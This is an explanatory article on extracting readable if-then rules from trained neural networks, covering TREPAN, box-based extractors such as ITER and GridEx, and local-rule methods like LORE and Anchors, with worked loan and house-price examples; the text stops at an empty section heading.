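# Extracting rules from trained neural networks with hyper-rectangles and clustering

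## What rule extraction from a trained network is

Rule extraction describes a trained neural network by a list of if-then rules short enough for a person to read. In one family of methods, each rule covers a rectangular region of the input space. For example, if a house has between 80 and 120 square metres and is between 2 and 5 kilometres from the centre, the rule predicts a price of 240,000. Some of these algorithms grow regions outward from single points, some divide up the whole input space, and others cluster the data and draw a box around each cluster. Rule extraction predates these methods. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces it to the late 1980s and to Gallant, who built expert systems with a neural network as the knowledge base and needed a way to explain their conclusions.

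### What a network computes, and why its weights are hard to read

A neural network trained on a table of data is a function. It takes a row of input features, such as a patient's measurements, and returns either a class (ill or well) or a number (a blood pressure). The first task is classification, the second regression. Small units, or neurons, do the computing. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function σ:

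y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A feedforward network has layers of units, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the known answers in the data.

Anyone who has the network can print every weight, but the weights don't explain much, for reasons that Craven and Shavlik set out in the 1990s in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*. Even then, a typical network had hundreds or thousands of parameters. In a network with more than one layer, a feature can raise the output in one range and lower it in another, and its effect depends on the values of the other features, so you can learn very little from one weight on its own. The units between input and output rarely correspond to anything a person has a word for, because a meaningful feature is usually represented by a pattern across many units, and each unit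 plays a part in many features. The network is therefore a black box, meaning a trained model whose inner workings a person cannot read.

The same article has an example small enough to do by hand. It is a network with five yes/no inputs, no hidden units, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. The output is yes when the weighted sum plus the bias is above zero. Craven and Shavlik leave the features abstract, but suppose they describe someone applying for a loan: has a steady job (6), owns a home (4), has savings (4), is married (0), has missed a payment (−4). The output is a prediction that the applicant will repay. Three rules describe this network:

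- IF job AND home AND savings THEN repays
- IF job AND home AND no missed payment THEN repays
- IF job AND savings AND no missed payment THEN repays

In the second rule, job and home give 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, which is above zero. Savings can only raise the sum and marriage doesn't affect it, so the network outputs yes whatever the other features are. Without the condition about missed payments, the sum could fall to −3, so that condition is necessary. The network outputs no for any applicant who matches none of the three rules.

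These rules are exact. Craven and Shavlik point out that any network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes has an exact description of this kind, because the number of possible inputs is finite. So *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), which proposes networks that can be read directly as logical formulas, goes too far in claiming that extraction after training always leaves an irreducible gap between the rules and the network. Approximation is usually necessary because there are too many possible rules. With n yes/no features there are 3ⁿ possible rules of the form "this and that and not the other", since each feature can appear, appear negated, or be absent. That makes 243 candidates for the loan network and about 3.5 billion for one with twenty inputs. Continuous inputs make exact extraction harder still, because the boundary between yes and no may be a curve that no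 finite set of simple conditions can follow exactly.

### The extraction task

Rule extraction takes a trained network and its training data and produces a description that a person can understand and that classifies cases as the network does. This definition, the usual one, comes from Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper on the TREPAN algorithm, *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The description is a surrogate, a readable model built to imitate the outputs of a black box. The network serves as an oracle, which means that the algorithm uses it only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs.

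*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule more strictly, as a statement about the network of the form "whenever the input meets this condition, the output meets that one", which either holds for every input or fails for some input. The three loan rules hold for every input. Most surrogates' rules wouldn't, and their builders don't require them to, instead reporting how often the rules and the network agree.

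Early algorithms searched through candidate rules and checked each one against the network, which runs into the 3ⁿ problem. In 1994, Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* recast extraction as the problem of learning the network's behaviour. In their experiments, this was more efficient than the search-based methods.

### Extraction and rule induction

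Rule induction is learning rules directly from data, with no black box in between. CART and C4.5, two standard programs that grow decision trees, both do this. An extractor can run much the same learning procedure on much the same table, with one column changed. Here are six invented loan applicants, with the answers that the network above gives for them. (Marriage has a weight of zero, so the table leaves it out.)

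| Applicant | Steady job | Owns home | Savings | Missed payment | Repaid, on record | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| D | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| E | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| F | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Rule induction fits rules to the recorded outcomes. The simplest rule that fits is "IF owns home THEN repays", which is right for all six people. Rule extraction instead fits rules to the network's answers, shown in the last column. The simplest rules that match all six answers are "IF job AND home THEN repays; IF job AND savings THEN repays; otherwise not". The induced rule describes borrowers, while the extracted rules describe the network and would be just as accurate a description if the network predicted repayment badly.

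The extracted rules are also slightly wrong. For a seventh applicant with a job and a home, no savings and a missed payment, they predict repayment, but the network computes 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3 and predicts no repayment. The mistake doesn't show in the six rows, but an extractor can find it by inventing such an applicant and querying the network as an oracle, then add the missing condition. Rule induction can't do this, because nobody knows whether an invented applicant would have repaid.

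Researchers judge extracted rules by several measures. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the black box. Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the true values in the data. Coverage is the share of the input space, or of test cases, to which at least one rule applies. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can read and use the rules, and researchers usually approximate it by counting rules and conditions.

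On the six applicants, the extracted rules have a fidelity of six out of six and an accuracy of four out of six. The induced rule has a fidelity of four out of six and an accuracy of six out of six. Tuning cannot give a surrogate full marks on both, because the network is wrong about C and E, and any surrogate that agrees with it there is wrong too. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and blamed it on a confusion of aims. Someone who wants an accurate model that people can read should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to know how the network behaves should ignore accuracy. For the second aim, it is even a bad sign if the rules are more accurate than the network, because they then describe something other than the network.

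If the aim is just an accurate readable model, why go through a network at all? The TREPAN experiments give one answer: the network's answers can be better material to learn from than the original labels. TREPAN first relabels every training example with the network's prediction. It then grows a decision tree, always expanding the node where it has most fidelity to gain. Before choosing each split it considers at least 1,000 cases, and where the data run short it makes up new ones by drawing values for each feature at random and querying the network for the class. The heart-disease table had only 303 rows, so for that one most of the cases were invented. The results, in percent of test cases:

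| Data set (rows) | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of C4.5, from recorded labels | Accuracy of TREPAN, from the network | Fidelity of TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303) | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters (468) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA (20,000) | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes (435) | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees beat C4.5's on all four data sets, by about 1 to nearly 11 points, though the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. Learning from the network seems to have helped. TREPAN can also use a richer kind of test ("at least two of these three conditions hold"), but Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, which uses that kind of test and learns from the recorded labels, and TREPAN beat it on every data set. The networks were small, with at most 40 hidden units in a single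 layer, and the comparison is thirty years old. The benefit also depends on the network being the better predictor. Where it isn't, Zhou says, people should use the better method and forget the network. This is also part of the case for using readable models from the start.

### How the field sorts extractors

Researchers mostly sort extractors by task, by the form of the output, and by how much of the network they use. *GridEx* (Sabbatini, Ciatto and Omicini, 2021) discusses all three criteria. TREPAN handles only classification, while ITER and GridEx, two of the main box methods, were designed for regression. CART can do both.

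Most extractors produce either a rule list or a decision tree, and one can usually convert either into the other. Readers can misread a rule list if they ignore its order. For example, "If Y then A; else if X and Z then C; else B" classifies all eight combinations of three yes/no features in one line, but its second condition applies only when the first is false.

Access to the network is the distinction that people argue about, and it goes back to Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Their starting point was that networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. By then there were enough extraction techniques to need a taxonomy, and the one they proposed has five dimensions, as El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, summarise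 it: the form of the rules, access to the network's internals, whether the method needs a special kind of network or training, the quality of the rules, and the cost of the algorithm. Later surveys have mainly used the second of these, which has three classes:

- Pedagogical extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs. TREPAN is the standard example.
- Decompositional extraction reads the weights or the hidden activations. Typically it finds rules for each hidden and output unit and then chains them together.
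- Eclectic extraction looks inside the network too, but writes rules that run directly from inputs to outputs.

*Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) extended the scheme three years later, and *Bern2Edge* (2026), a paper on running networks on small devices, still divides earlier work into pedagogical and decompositional methods. But the boundary between the two is unclear. Thrun's validity-interval analysis propagates ranges of activation through the network to test whether a rule holds. Zhou classifies it as pedagogical, while the largest review of the field lists Thrun's 1994 method as decompositional.

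A method's access to the network determines which models it works on. A pedagogical extractor works on any model that returns predictions, including models that are not neural networks, while a decompositional one works only on the architecture it was designed for. REFANN, a decompositional method for regression, requires a network with a single hidden layer and has to prune that layer first. It is a reasonable guess that pedagogical methods are less precise because they have less information to use, but the surveys that repeat this present it as an expectation, not a measured result. In *Towards a unified model for symbolic knowledge extraction with hypercube-based methods*, Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues (2023) accept that pedagogical methods may be less precise, but add that an extractor's performance depends strictly on the task. They class the box methods as pedagogical.

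### How many methods exist

*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review in ACM Computing Surveys, has the largest count of extraction methods, at 132. Nearly half are pedagogical. The review has no eclectic class and counts any method that reads even a small part of the internals as decompositional. Most of the 132 work only on classifiers, a small number were designed for regression, and only a few can do both. Most produce rule lists, and the great majority use conditions on one feature at a time, as box rules do. The reviewers found no methods designed for unsupervised or reinforcement learning.

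The count of 132 methods is generous because it includes CART, C4.5 and CN2, which are general rule-induction algorithms that extract rules from a network only when they are trained on its outputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who kept to feedforward networks and left out fuzzy rules, ended up with 89 papers. Sabbatini, one of the reviewers behind the larger count, is also an author of at least three of the methods on the list.

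Ciatto and colleagues found runnable code for only 27 of the 132 methods, or 20.5%. Only 10 of those were reusable libraries, and the other 17 were code written for one paper's experiments. This shortage of software may partly explain why the field has had less influence than its size suggests. Craven and Shavlik (1999) were already complaining about that limited influence in *Rule Extraction*, after the field's first decade. The box methods have better software support than average because the Italian group that designed several of them also maintains PSyKE, a Python library. As of 2023 it offered six extractors: TREPAN, CART, a classification method named REAL, and the box methods ITER, GridEx and GridREx.

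## Rules over rectangular regions of the input space

A box is a region of the input space with one interval for each feature. With n features, where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits on feature i, the box is the product of the intervals:

H = [l₁, u₁] × [l₂, u₂] × … × [lₙ, uₙ]

A case x is inside the box H if each feature value is inside the matching interval. With two features, such as a house's size and its distance from the centre, a box is a rectangle. Researchers usually call boxes "hypercubes", although their sides differ in length and often in units. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) also allows infinite limits, so "income above 900" is a box.

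A box rule has the form

x ∈ Hᵢ → y = fᵢ(x)

If case x is in box i, the rule predicts fᵢ(x). The function fᵢ is the rule's local output, and it should be close to what the network P returns for every x in the box. The surrounding box is the smallest one that contains all the training data, so it runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each feature. Rules confined to this box don't apply outside it. If the largest house in the data has 300 square metres, no rule covers a house of 400, though the network still returns a price for it.

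### Three steps and five aims

Sabbatini and colleagues describe all box extractors with one model, whether they grow boxes from points, as ITER does, or divide up the whole space, as GridEx does. It has three steps:

1. Divide the input space into disjoint boxes.
2. For each box, find a local output that approximates the network there.
3. Write one rule per box.

In practice, an algorithm does steps 1 and 2 together, because it can't evaluate a box until it has tried to fit something inside it. As in TREPAN, the fit uses the network's outputs, and the extractor can query the network on random points in boxes that hold too few training cases.

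The model gives five aims for the partition:

- cover the whole input space
- keep the boxes disjoint
- use as few boxes as possible
- make the cases within each box as similar as possible
- make the prediction error in each box as small as possible

No partition can fully meet all five, and the conflict between them gets worse as the number of features grows. The surrounding box covers all the data with a single rule, but that rule must give one answer, or one formula, for every input. Putting a tiny box around each training case gives no error on those cases, but it takes as many rules as there are cases and covers almost none of the space. Keeping the boxes disjoint can also require more rules. If the network outputs yes on a region shaped like a plus sign, two overlapping boxes can describe it exactly, but three are needed if the boxes must be disjoint.

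One way to limit the number of boxes is to keep only those that contain training cases. Another is to stop after a fixed number of iterations, but this can leave out regions that matter, and the surrogate then has no prediction for cases there. Dropping empty boxes is easier to defend, since future cases will probably resemble past ones. But the network also produces outputs in the empty regions, and an auditor who wants to know how it treats unusual cases may care about those regions.

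### Local outputs, and when two boxes are similar

A rule's output can be a class label, a constant or a linear formula. The label is the class the network predicts most often in the box, the constant is the mean or median of the network's outputs there, and the linear formula is fitted to those outputs. ITER and GridEx use constants, while GridREx, a later version of GridEx, uses linear formulas.

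To keep the number of rules down, an extractor has to know when two neighbouring boxes could share a rule. Sabbatini and colleagues separate closeness of inputs, which is easy to check, from closeness of outputs, for which each kind of local output has its own test. Here P(H) stands for the network's answers on the points in H, and mae(f, H) for the mean absolute error of f on those points, measured against the network. Two boxes H₁ and H₂ are similar if:

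- for class labels, mode(P(H₁)) = mode(P(H₂)), meaning that the most frequent class is the same in both
- for constants, |mean(P(H₁)) − mean(P(H₂))| < θ, where the user chooses θ
- for linear formulas, mae(f₁,₂, H₁ ∪ H₂) ≤ ½ (mae(f₁, H₁) + mae(f₂, H₂)), where f₁ and f₂ are the separate fits and f₁,₂ is a single fit to both boxes together

The test for class labels does not account for how mixed the network's outputs are within a box. A box where the network outputs "ill" for 51% of points counts as similar to one where it outputs "ill" for 100%.

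The test for constants depends on the units of the output, so a sensible θ might be 5,000 for house prices and 5 for blood pressure. Each box in a chain can also pass the test with the next even when the boxes at the ends are far apart. With θ = 5, boxes with means 0, 4, 8 and 12 are each similar to the next, but the first and last differ by 12. An extractor therefore has to recompute the means after every merge. The test also ignores spread, so a box where the network always outputs 50 passes with a neighbour where the outputs jump between 0 and 100 but average 50. Sabbatini and colleagues recognise this problem and propose using the test for linear formulas on boxes where the output varies a lot.

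That test almost never passes in the situation where it should be most useful. Suppose that both boxes hold the same number of points and that each separate fit has the lowest mean absolute error any linear formula can achieve in its box. Call these errors e₁ and e₂. The merged formula is also linear, so its error is at least e₁ on the points in H₁ and at least e₂ on those in H₂. Because the boxes hold equal numbers of points, its error on the union is the average of its errors in the two boxes, which is at least ½(e₁ + e₂). The test requires this error to be at most ½(e₁ + e₂), so the merged formula passes only if it is as good in each box as that box's own best fit. Sabbatini and colleagues describe the condition as the merged fit doing better than the average of the separate ones, which is impossible under these assumptions. If the separate errors are both 1.00 and the merged error is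 1.01, the extractor keeps two rules to avoid a 1% increase in error.

The clearest case for merging is a network that is exactly linear across both boxes, so that all three errors are zero. *Hypercube-Based Methods for Symbolic Knowledge Extraction* (Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues, 2022), which presents the workshop version of the model, uses the inequality above as its test, and the merge passes because 0 ≤ 0. The 2023 article instead divides by the sum of the separate errors, which gives 0/0.

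When the boxes hold different numbers of points, the test can give the wrong result because its limit weights both boxes equally. Suppose H₁ has 90 points and an error of 1, and H₂ has 10 points and an error of 9. The two separate rules have an average error of (90 × 1 + 10 × 9) / 100 = 1.8, but the limit for the merged rule is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, so the test can accept a merger that nearly triples the error. If the errors are swapped, the separate rules average 8.2 and the limit is still 5, so no merger can pass, even if one formula is the best possible in both boxes.

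The result also depends on the fitting method. Standard linear regression minimises squared error, while the test uses absolute error, so the separate fits may not be the best by the test's measure. Suppose each box is fitted with a constant instead of a line. If the outputs are 0, 0, 3 in one box and 0, 0, −3 in the other, the means are 1 and −1, and each box has a mean absolute error of 4/3. The merged mean is 0, with an error of 1, so the merger passes because the constants were chosen to minimise squared error. A better test would weight each box's error by its number of points and allow the merger if the error rises by less than some tolerance θ.

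### Writing the rules out

The last step turns each box into the condition of a rule and its local output into the conclusion. A box over n features needs at most n interval conditions, and the rule can omit features that don't matter. PSyKE, the Italian group's Python library, writes the result in Prolog, a logic programming language, or as an ontology in the web format OWL, which other programs can read. A PSyKE extractor consists of a trained model and a description of the features. Its "extract" operation returns the rules for a given data set, and its "predict" operation applies those rules in place of the model.

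In Prolog the conclusion stands on the left, the symbol ":-" means "if", and the conditions follow. The 2023 article has rules for Iris, a table of 150 flowers from three species. One of them, which CART extracted, is:

`iris(SL, SW, PL, PW, setosa) :- PL =< 2.35.`

The four variables are the length and width of the sepals and petals, so the first clause outputs setosa if the petals are at most 2.35 centimetres long. The next outputs versicolor if the petals are at most 1.75 centimetres wide. The last outputs virginica with no conditions, so on its own it would match every flower. Prolog tries clauses from the top, which makes this an ordered rule list. The versicolor rule therefore applies only to a difference box, the narrow-petalled flowers minus the short-petalled ones.

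On the same data, GridEx produced one interval of petal length for each of the three species: 0.8 to 2.2, 2.6 to 4.8 and 4.8 to 6.9. The order of these rules matters only for a flower at exactly 4.8. But no rule covers lengths between 2.2 and 2.6, because no training flower fell there.

PSyKE's package page also has sample Iris rules, but they seem to swap two species. They give versicolor wider petals than virginica, the opposite of the 2023 rules. Anyone who knows irises would notice, which is a small point in favour of readable rules.

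### Trees and other kinds of rules

Every path from the root of an ordinary decision tree to a leaf describes a box through its tests, such as "age at most 25" and "income at most 900". In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) write such tests as intervals, with infinity as the missing bound. The boxes of a tree's leaves don't overlap and together cover the whole input space, so a tree automatically meets the first two of the five aims.

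The reverse doesn't hold, since some sets of disjoint boxes don't come from any tree. Take a square with sides of length 3 and arrange four rectangles around a central unit square like the arms of a pinwheel:

| Box | Horizontal range | Vertical range |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Right | 2 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Top | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Left | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Centre | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

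A tree has to begin with a straight cut across the whole square, and every such cut splits at least one of these boxes. For instance, a vertical cut at 1 splits the bottom box, and one at 2 splits the top box. A tree can still describe the pattern, but it needs extra leaves. Box extractors that don't work by repeated cutting don't have to split the boxes this way.

Finding boxes takes more queries when they may overlap. Black and colleagues proved how many questions to an oracle are necessary when n points carry k labels and the points of each label fit in a box of their own. If the boxes may overlap, the number grows as kd·log(n/kd), where d is the number of features. If the boxes are the leaves of a tree with a small fixed number of leaves, it grows only as d + log n, because one cut in a tree separates whole groups of boxes at once, while in the general case a learner has to locate essentially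 every face of every box. The standard learner for overlapping boxes assumes that if some points have the same label, every point in the smallest box around them has it too, and so does not query those points. This assumption is unsafe for a neural network, which may well reject a loan applicant who lies between two applicants it accepts. The proofs therefore describe how hard it is to find boxes that exist, which is easier than approximating a network with boxes.

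Other rules describe regions that aren't boxes. An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of features with a constant, as in "income minus three times the repayment is above 500", so its boundary can slant. An M-of-N rule, a kind of test TREPAN can use, covers a union of overlapping boxes. There are three boxes for "at least two of these three conditions" and 252 for "at least five of these ten". In a fuzzy rule, a condition can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. Ciatto and colleagues think most extraction methods avoid such rules partly because conditions on single features let an algorithm deal with one feature at a time.

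### A diagonal boundary

The simplest example of a network that is hard to describe with boxes has two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1, and outputs A when y is greater than x and B otherwise. No finite number of boxes can describe this network exactly, though a single oblique rule can.

Cut the square into k vertical strips of width 1/k. The diagonal crosses each strip from one corner of a small square to the opposite corner. Cut the strip horizontally at the midpoint of that crossing, and label the upper part A and the lower part B. Two triangles in each strip now have the wrong label. Their shorter sides have length 1/(2k), so each has an area of 1/(8k²) and the two together 1/(4k²). Over all k strips the misclassified area is

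k × 1/(4k²) = 1/(4k)

For an error of 1% you need k = 25, which gives 50 disjoint boxes. For 0.1% you need 500 boxes. An ordered list can use about half as many rules (for 1%, 25 boxes labelled A and a final "otherwise B"), but the number still grows tenfold each time the error shrinks tenfold.

Rules with constant outputs also need many boxes to approximate a sloping output. If a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and outputs x, then k equal intervals with constant outputs have a mean absolute error of 1/(4k), so an error of 1% again takes 25 intervals. If the output within a box can be a linear function of x, one box is enough. Linear outputs don't help with the diagonal between A and B, because there the boundary slopes, not the output.

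With more features the count depends on how many of them the boundary involves. If it is still y = x and the other features are irrelevant, 50 boxes are enough however many features there are. But suppose that the network outputs A when the last of d features is greater than the average of all the others, which for d = 2 is the same diagonal. Divide each of the other d − 1 features into k parts. This makes kᵈ⁻¹ columns, and cutting each column once, at the average height of the boundary inside it, gives 2kᵈ⁻¹ boxes. The error is 1/(4k) for two features, 1/(6k) for three, 7/(60k) for five and about 0.077/k for ten. So k can be smaller when there are more features, but this hardly matters:

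| Features | Parts per feature for 1% error | Disjoint boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 17 | 578 |
| 5 | 12 | 41,472 |
| 10 | 8 | 268,435,456 |

These counts are for a regular grid, with error measured over the whole space. Real data occupy a small part of that space, and an extractor that only has to match the network on 1,000 recorded cases needs at most 1,000 boxes. The table is still a good reason to doubt that a short list of boxes can describe a network everywhere when many features trade off against each other.

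Research on decision trees has long recognised the problem. *ODTE* (2024) calls it the "ladder" effect, and oblique trees have offered a way round it since 1994. Slanted boundaries also occur in real data. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) compares small trees on real datasets. On a diabetes dataset with 1,146 rows and 19 features, trees with two slanted splits reached a test accuracy of 76.5%. Ordinary trees of depth two, which can have up to three splits, reached 63.5%, even though ConTree, the algorithm that built them, searches for the best possible tree of that form. These trees learned from the data and not from a network, but a network trained on the same data could easily learn a similar boundary. The slanted trees are shorter, but a split that combines up to 19 features may not be any easier to read.

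Finding the best set of boxes is also hard. *Proper decision trees* (2025) notes that even finding the smallest ordinary decision tree is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Most practical extractors produce a reasonable partition rather than search for the best one.

### Rules around a single case

All of this assumes that the rules should describe the network's behaviour across its inputs. The rest of the box methods produce global rules of this kind. A local rule explains one decision and covers the inputs around that case. Even a complicated boundary may be simple enough near a single applicant for one box to describe it.

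LORE, a method by Guidotti and colleagues, builds about 1,000 artificial neighbours of the case being explained. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidates and keeps the best. The black box should give half of the neighbours the same answer as the original case and half a different one. LORE then grows a decision tree on the neighbours, and the path that the case follows through the tree becomes the rule. In their example, the rule for a refused loan is that the applicant is at most 25, has no job and wants more than 5,000. LORE also looks for nearby paths with the opposite outcome, such as being over 25 and asking for 5,000 or less, which show the applicant what would have changed the decision.

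Guidotti and colleagues compared these local trees with a single global tree on three datasets about people, using three kinds of black box, one of them a neural network. On the German credit data, the local trees matched the black box on the case being explained 92.5% of the time, and the global tree 88.0%. On the COMPAS criminal-justice data, the figures were 94.2% and 90.2%, and the local trees had an average depth of about 5, against 12 for the global tree. They also report a much larger gap in fidelity on the German data, 0.988 against 0.571, but that comparison isn't fair to the global tree, because each local tree is scored on its own artificial neighbours and the global tree on the whole test set.

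Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule, called an anchor, that is sufficient for the black box's prediction on a given case. The black box must make the same prediction for at least 95% of the cases that satisfy the rule, and among the rules that meet this threshold, they prefer the one that covers the most cases. The search starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one by one, querying the black box on random variations of the case. One of their anchors for a loan model is a box over two features, which predicts a good loan when the credit score is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between 5,400 and 10,000 dollars.

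A single anchor covers only a small share of cases. For neural networks with two layers of 50 units, the average anchor applied to 16.6% of test cases on the lending data, 7.6% on income data and 1.1% on data about released prisoners. An anchor close to a decision boundary can be so specific that it is nearly useless. Ribeiro and colleagues show an anchor with nine conditions for a person to whom the model gave a 57% chance of a high salary.

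A collection of local rules may not describe the whole network. For a tree-based model of the prisoner data, ten well-chosen anchors covered about half of the test cases, and the other half had no rule. Anchors can also overlap and contradict each other, which can't happen in a partition into disjoint boxes.

In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in a more recent method, CoBoT. They applied it to a neural network with four hidden layers that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three age classes. For each case, CoBoT first runs LIME, which fits a linear formula around the case, to find up to three features that matter most there. It then places the case in a box over those features, and enlarges, dissolves or adds boxes whenever a box gives a different class from the network. The final 20 boxes give the same class as the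 network for all 4,177 recorded cases.

The rule set is short, but its 20 boxes lie in 16 different combinations of features. To choose the combination for a new animal, LIME queries the network on 5,000 variations of that animal, so a reader without the network can't tell which box to use. Müller and colleagues also don't guarantee that the boxes will agree with the network on cases CoBoT hasn't processed yet. The network itself was right only 64% of the time, and the boxes reproduce its errors.

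Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, study the largest box around a case in which a simple formula stays within a chosen distance ε of the black box. Checking a given box takes only 459 random points from it, however many features there are. If they all pass, you can be 99% confident that the formula is close enough in at least 99% of the box. Havasi and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed to find the largest such box grows, in the worst case, like the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for 10 features, 184,756 for 20 and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm finds an interval for each feature separately and then combines the features step by step, which gives a large box but not necessarily the largest.

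## Growing boxes from points, or bottom-up extraction

A bottom-up extractor starts with tiny, almost point-sized boxes and enlarges them until they fill the space or run into each other. The main algorithm of this kind is ITER (Huysmans, Baesens and Vanthienen, 2006), which is designed for regression and, like the other box methods, is pedagogical.

In rule induction, "bottom-up" has a slightly different meaning. Martens, Huysmans and colleagues (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, describe it as a specific-to-general search that starts with a very specific rule and in each round drops the condition that matters least to the rule's accuracy. ITER generalises more gradually, by widening one interval at a time. Once an interval spans a feature's whole range, the rule no longer needs a condition on that feature.

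### How ITER works

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Place one or more tiny boxes at random positions inside the surrounding box.
2. For every existing box, build two candidate boxes per feature, one on each side. A candidate is a thin slab that covers a whole face of its box and is one step thick. It may not overlap another box or stick out of the surrounding box.
3. Estimate the network's mean output in each candidate, using the training cases there or random points on which to query the network.
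4. Across all boxes, pick the candidate whose mean is closest to the mean of the box it touches. If the difference is at most θ, merge the two. If it is larger, the candidate becomes a new box.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the boxes fill the surrounding box, when no candidate fits any more, or when the number of iterations reaches a limit.

Each finished box then becomes a rule that predicts the mean output inside it. The user sets four parameters:

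| Parameter | If it is larger | If it is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Number of starting boxes | Growth begins in more places, but the boxes may cut one uniform region into several rules | Fewer needless divisions, but everything depends on where the first box lands |
| Step (0.05 by default) | Fewer iterations, but the edges of the boxes are less exact | More exact edges, but more iterations |
| Threshold θ | Fewer and cruder rules | More rules, each with less variation inside it |
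| Iteration limit | A better chance of full coverage, but a longer run | The run may end with parts of the space uncovered |

The step has to be small enough for the threshold θ. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 that outputs x. If a box has width w and the step is s, the mean output in the next slab differs from the mean in the box by (w + s)/2. The slab joins the box only if this difference is at most θ, so no box can grow wider than 2θ. A mean error of 0.01 takes 25 intervals, so θ has to be 0.02. But with the default step of 0.05, a new box is already wider than 2θ. No later slab can join it, and the result is about 20 boxes however far the user lowers θ. A step of 0.01 solves this but takes about 100 iterations instead of 20.

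### A run with two features

Suppose a network predicts house prices from size and nearness to the centre, both scaled from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. It returns 100,000 for small remote houses, 200,000 for large remote ones, 400,000 for small central ones and 700,000 for large central ones. ITER starts from one point, at size 0.2 and nearness 0.3, with a step of 0.1 and θ = 50,000.

| Iterations | What happens | Boxes |
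|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | The first box grows until it covers all small remote houses | 1 |
| 11 | The closest candidate is now the strip of slightly larger houses, which differs by 100,000, so it becomes a new box | 2 |
| 12–15 | The new box grows to the right until it covers all large remote houses | 2 |
| 16 | The closest candidate is the strip above the first box, which differs by 300,000, so it becomes a new box | 3 |
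| 17–20 | This box grows upward until it covers all small central houses | 3 |
| 21 | The strip to the right of the third box differs by 300,000 and becomes a new box | 4 |
| 22–25 | The fourth box grows to the right and fills the last quarter | 4 |

After 25 iterations, ITER has four exactly correct rules. The later boxes take only five iterations each because a new box starts with the full length of the face it grows from.

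The result is this clean only because the starting point was a whole number of steps from the dividing lines. If the first box starts at size 0.23, its right edge moves to 0.33 and then 0.43, and the next strip runs from 0.43 to 0.53. The network's mean output there is 130,000, which is within the threshold, so the strip joins the box. Houses with sizes between 0.50 and 0.53 now have a predicted price of about 106,000, while the network's output for them is 200,000. Lowering θ to 20,000 prevents this merger, but the strip then becomes a box of its own, with a predicted price of 130,000 that the network does not return for any house.

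### Boxes that block one another

With several starting boxes, ITER can get stuck before it has covered the space. This happens, for example, when four boxes grow into the pinwheel of four rectangles around a central square. The bottom box can't grow upward, because a slab across its whole upper face would overlap the left box. Similarly, the top box stops the left box from growing to the right, the right box blocks the top one, and the bottom box blocks the right one. No candidate fits, so the run ends with a hole in the middle covering a ninth of the area, and the rules give no prediction for a house that falls there.

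The hole can appear regardless of what the network outputs, even if it returns the same number everywhere and one rule would have been enough. More features make the problem worse, because each face then extends along more features and a neighbour that overlaps any part of a face blocks the whole slab.

Huysmans and colleagues knew about this. In their 2021 paper on GridEx, Sabbatini and colleagues reproduce a two-feature example from the original article in which the boxes leave the centre uncovered, and they discuss the two remedies the article proposed.

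One option is to start additional, smaller boxes in the gaps. In the pinwheel, a fifth box fills the hole and adds one rule to the list. Sabbatini and colleagues accept that this works on simple data, but on complex data the remaining gaps get ever smaller and need many tiny boxes. The rules may then cover everything, but there are too many to read.

The other remedy is to use a smaller step, but this takes more iterations and more time, so ITER is more likely to reach its iteration limit before the boxes form a useful partition. A smaller step also can't repair a pinwheel that has already formed, because no slab fits there, however thin. The user has to run ITER again and hope the boxes meet differently.

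### What growth costs

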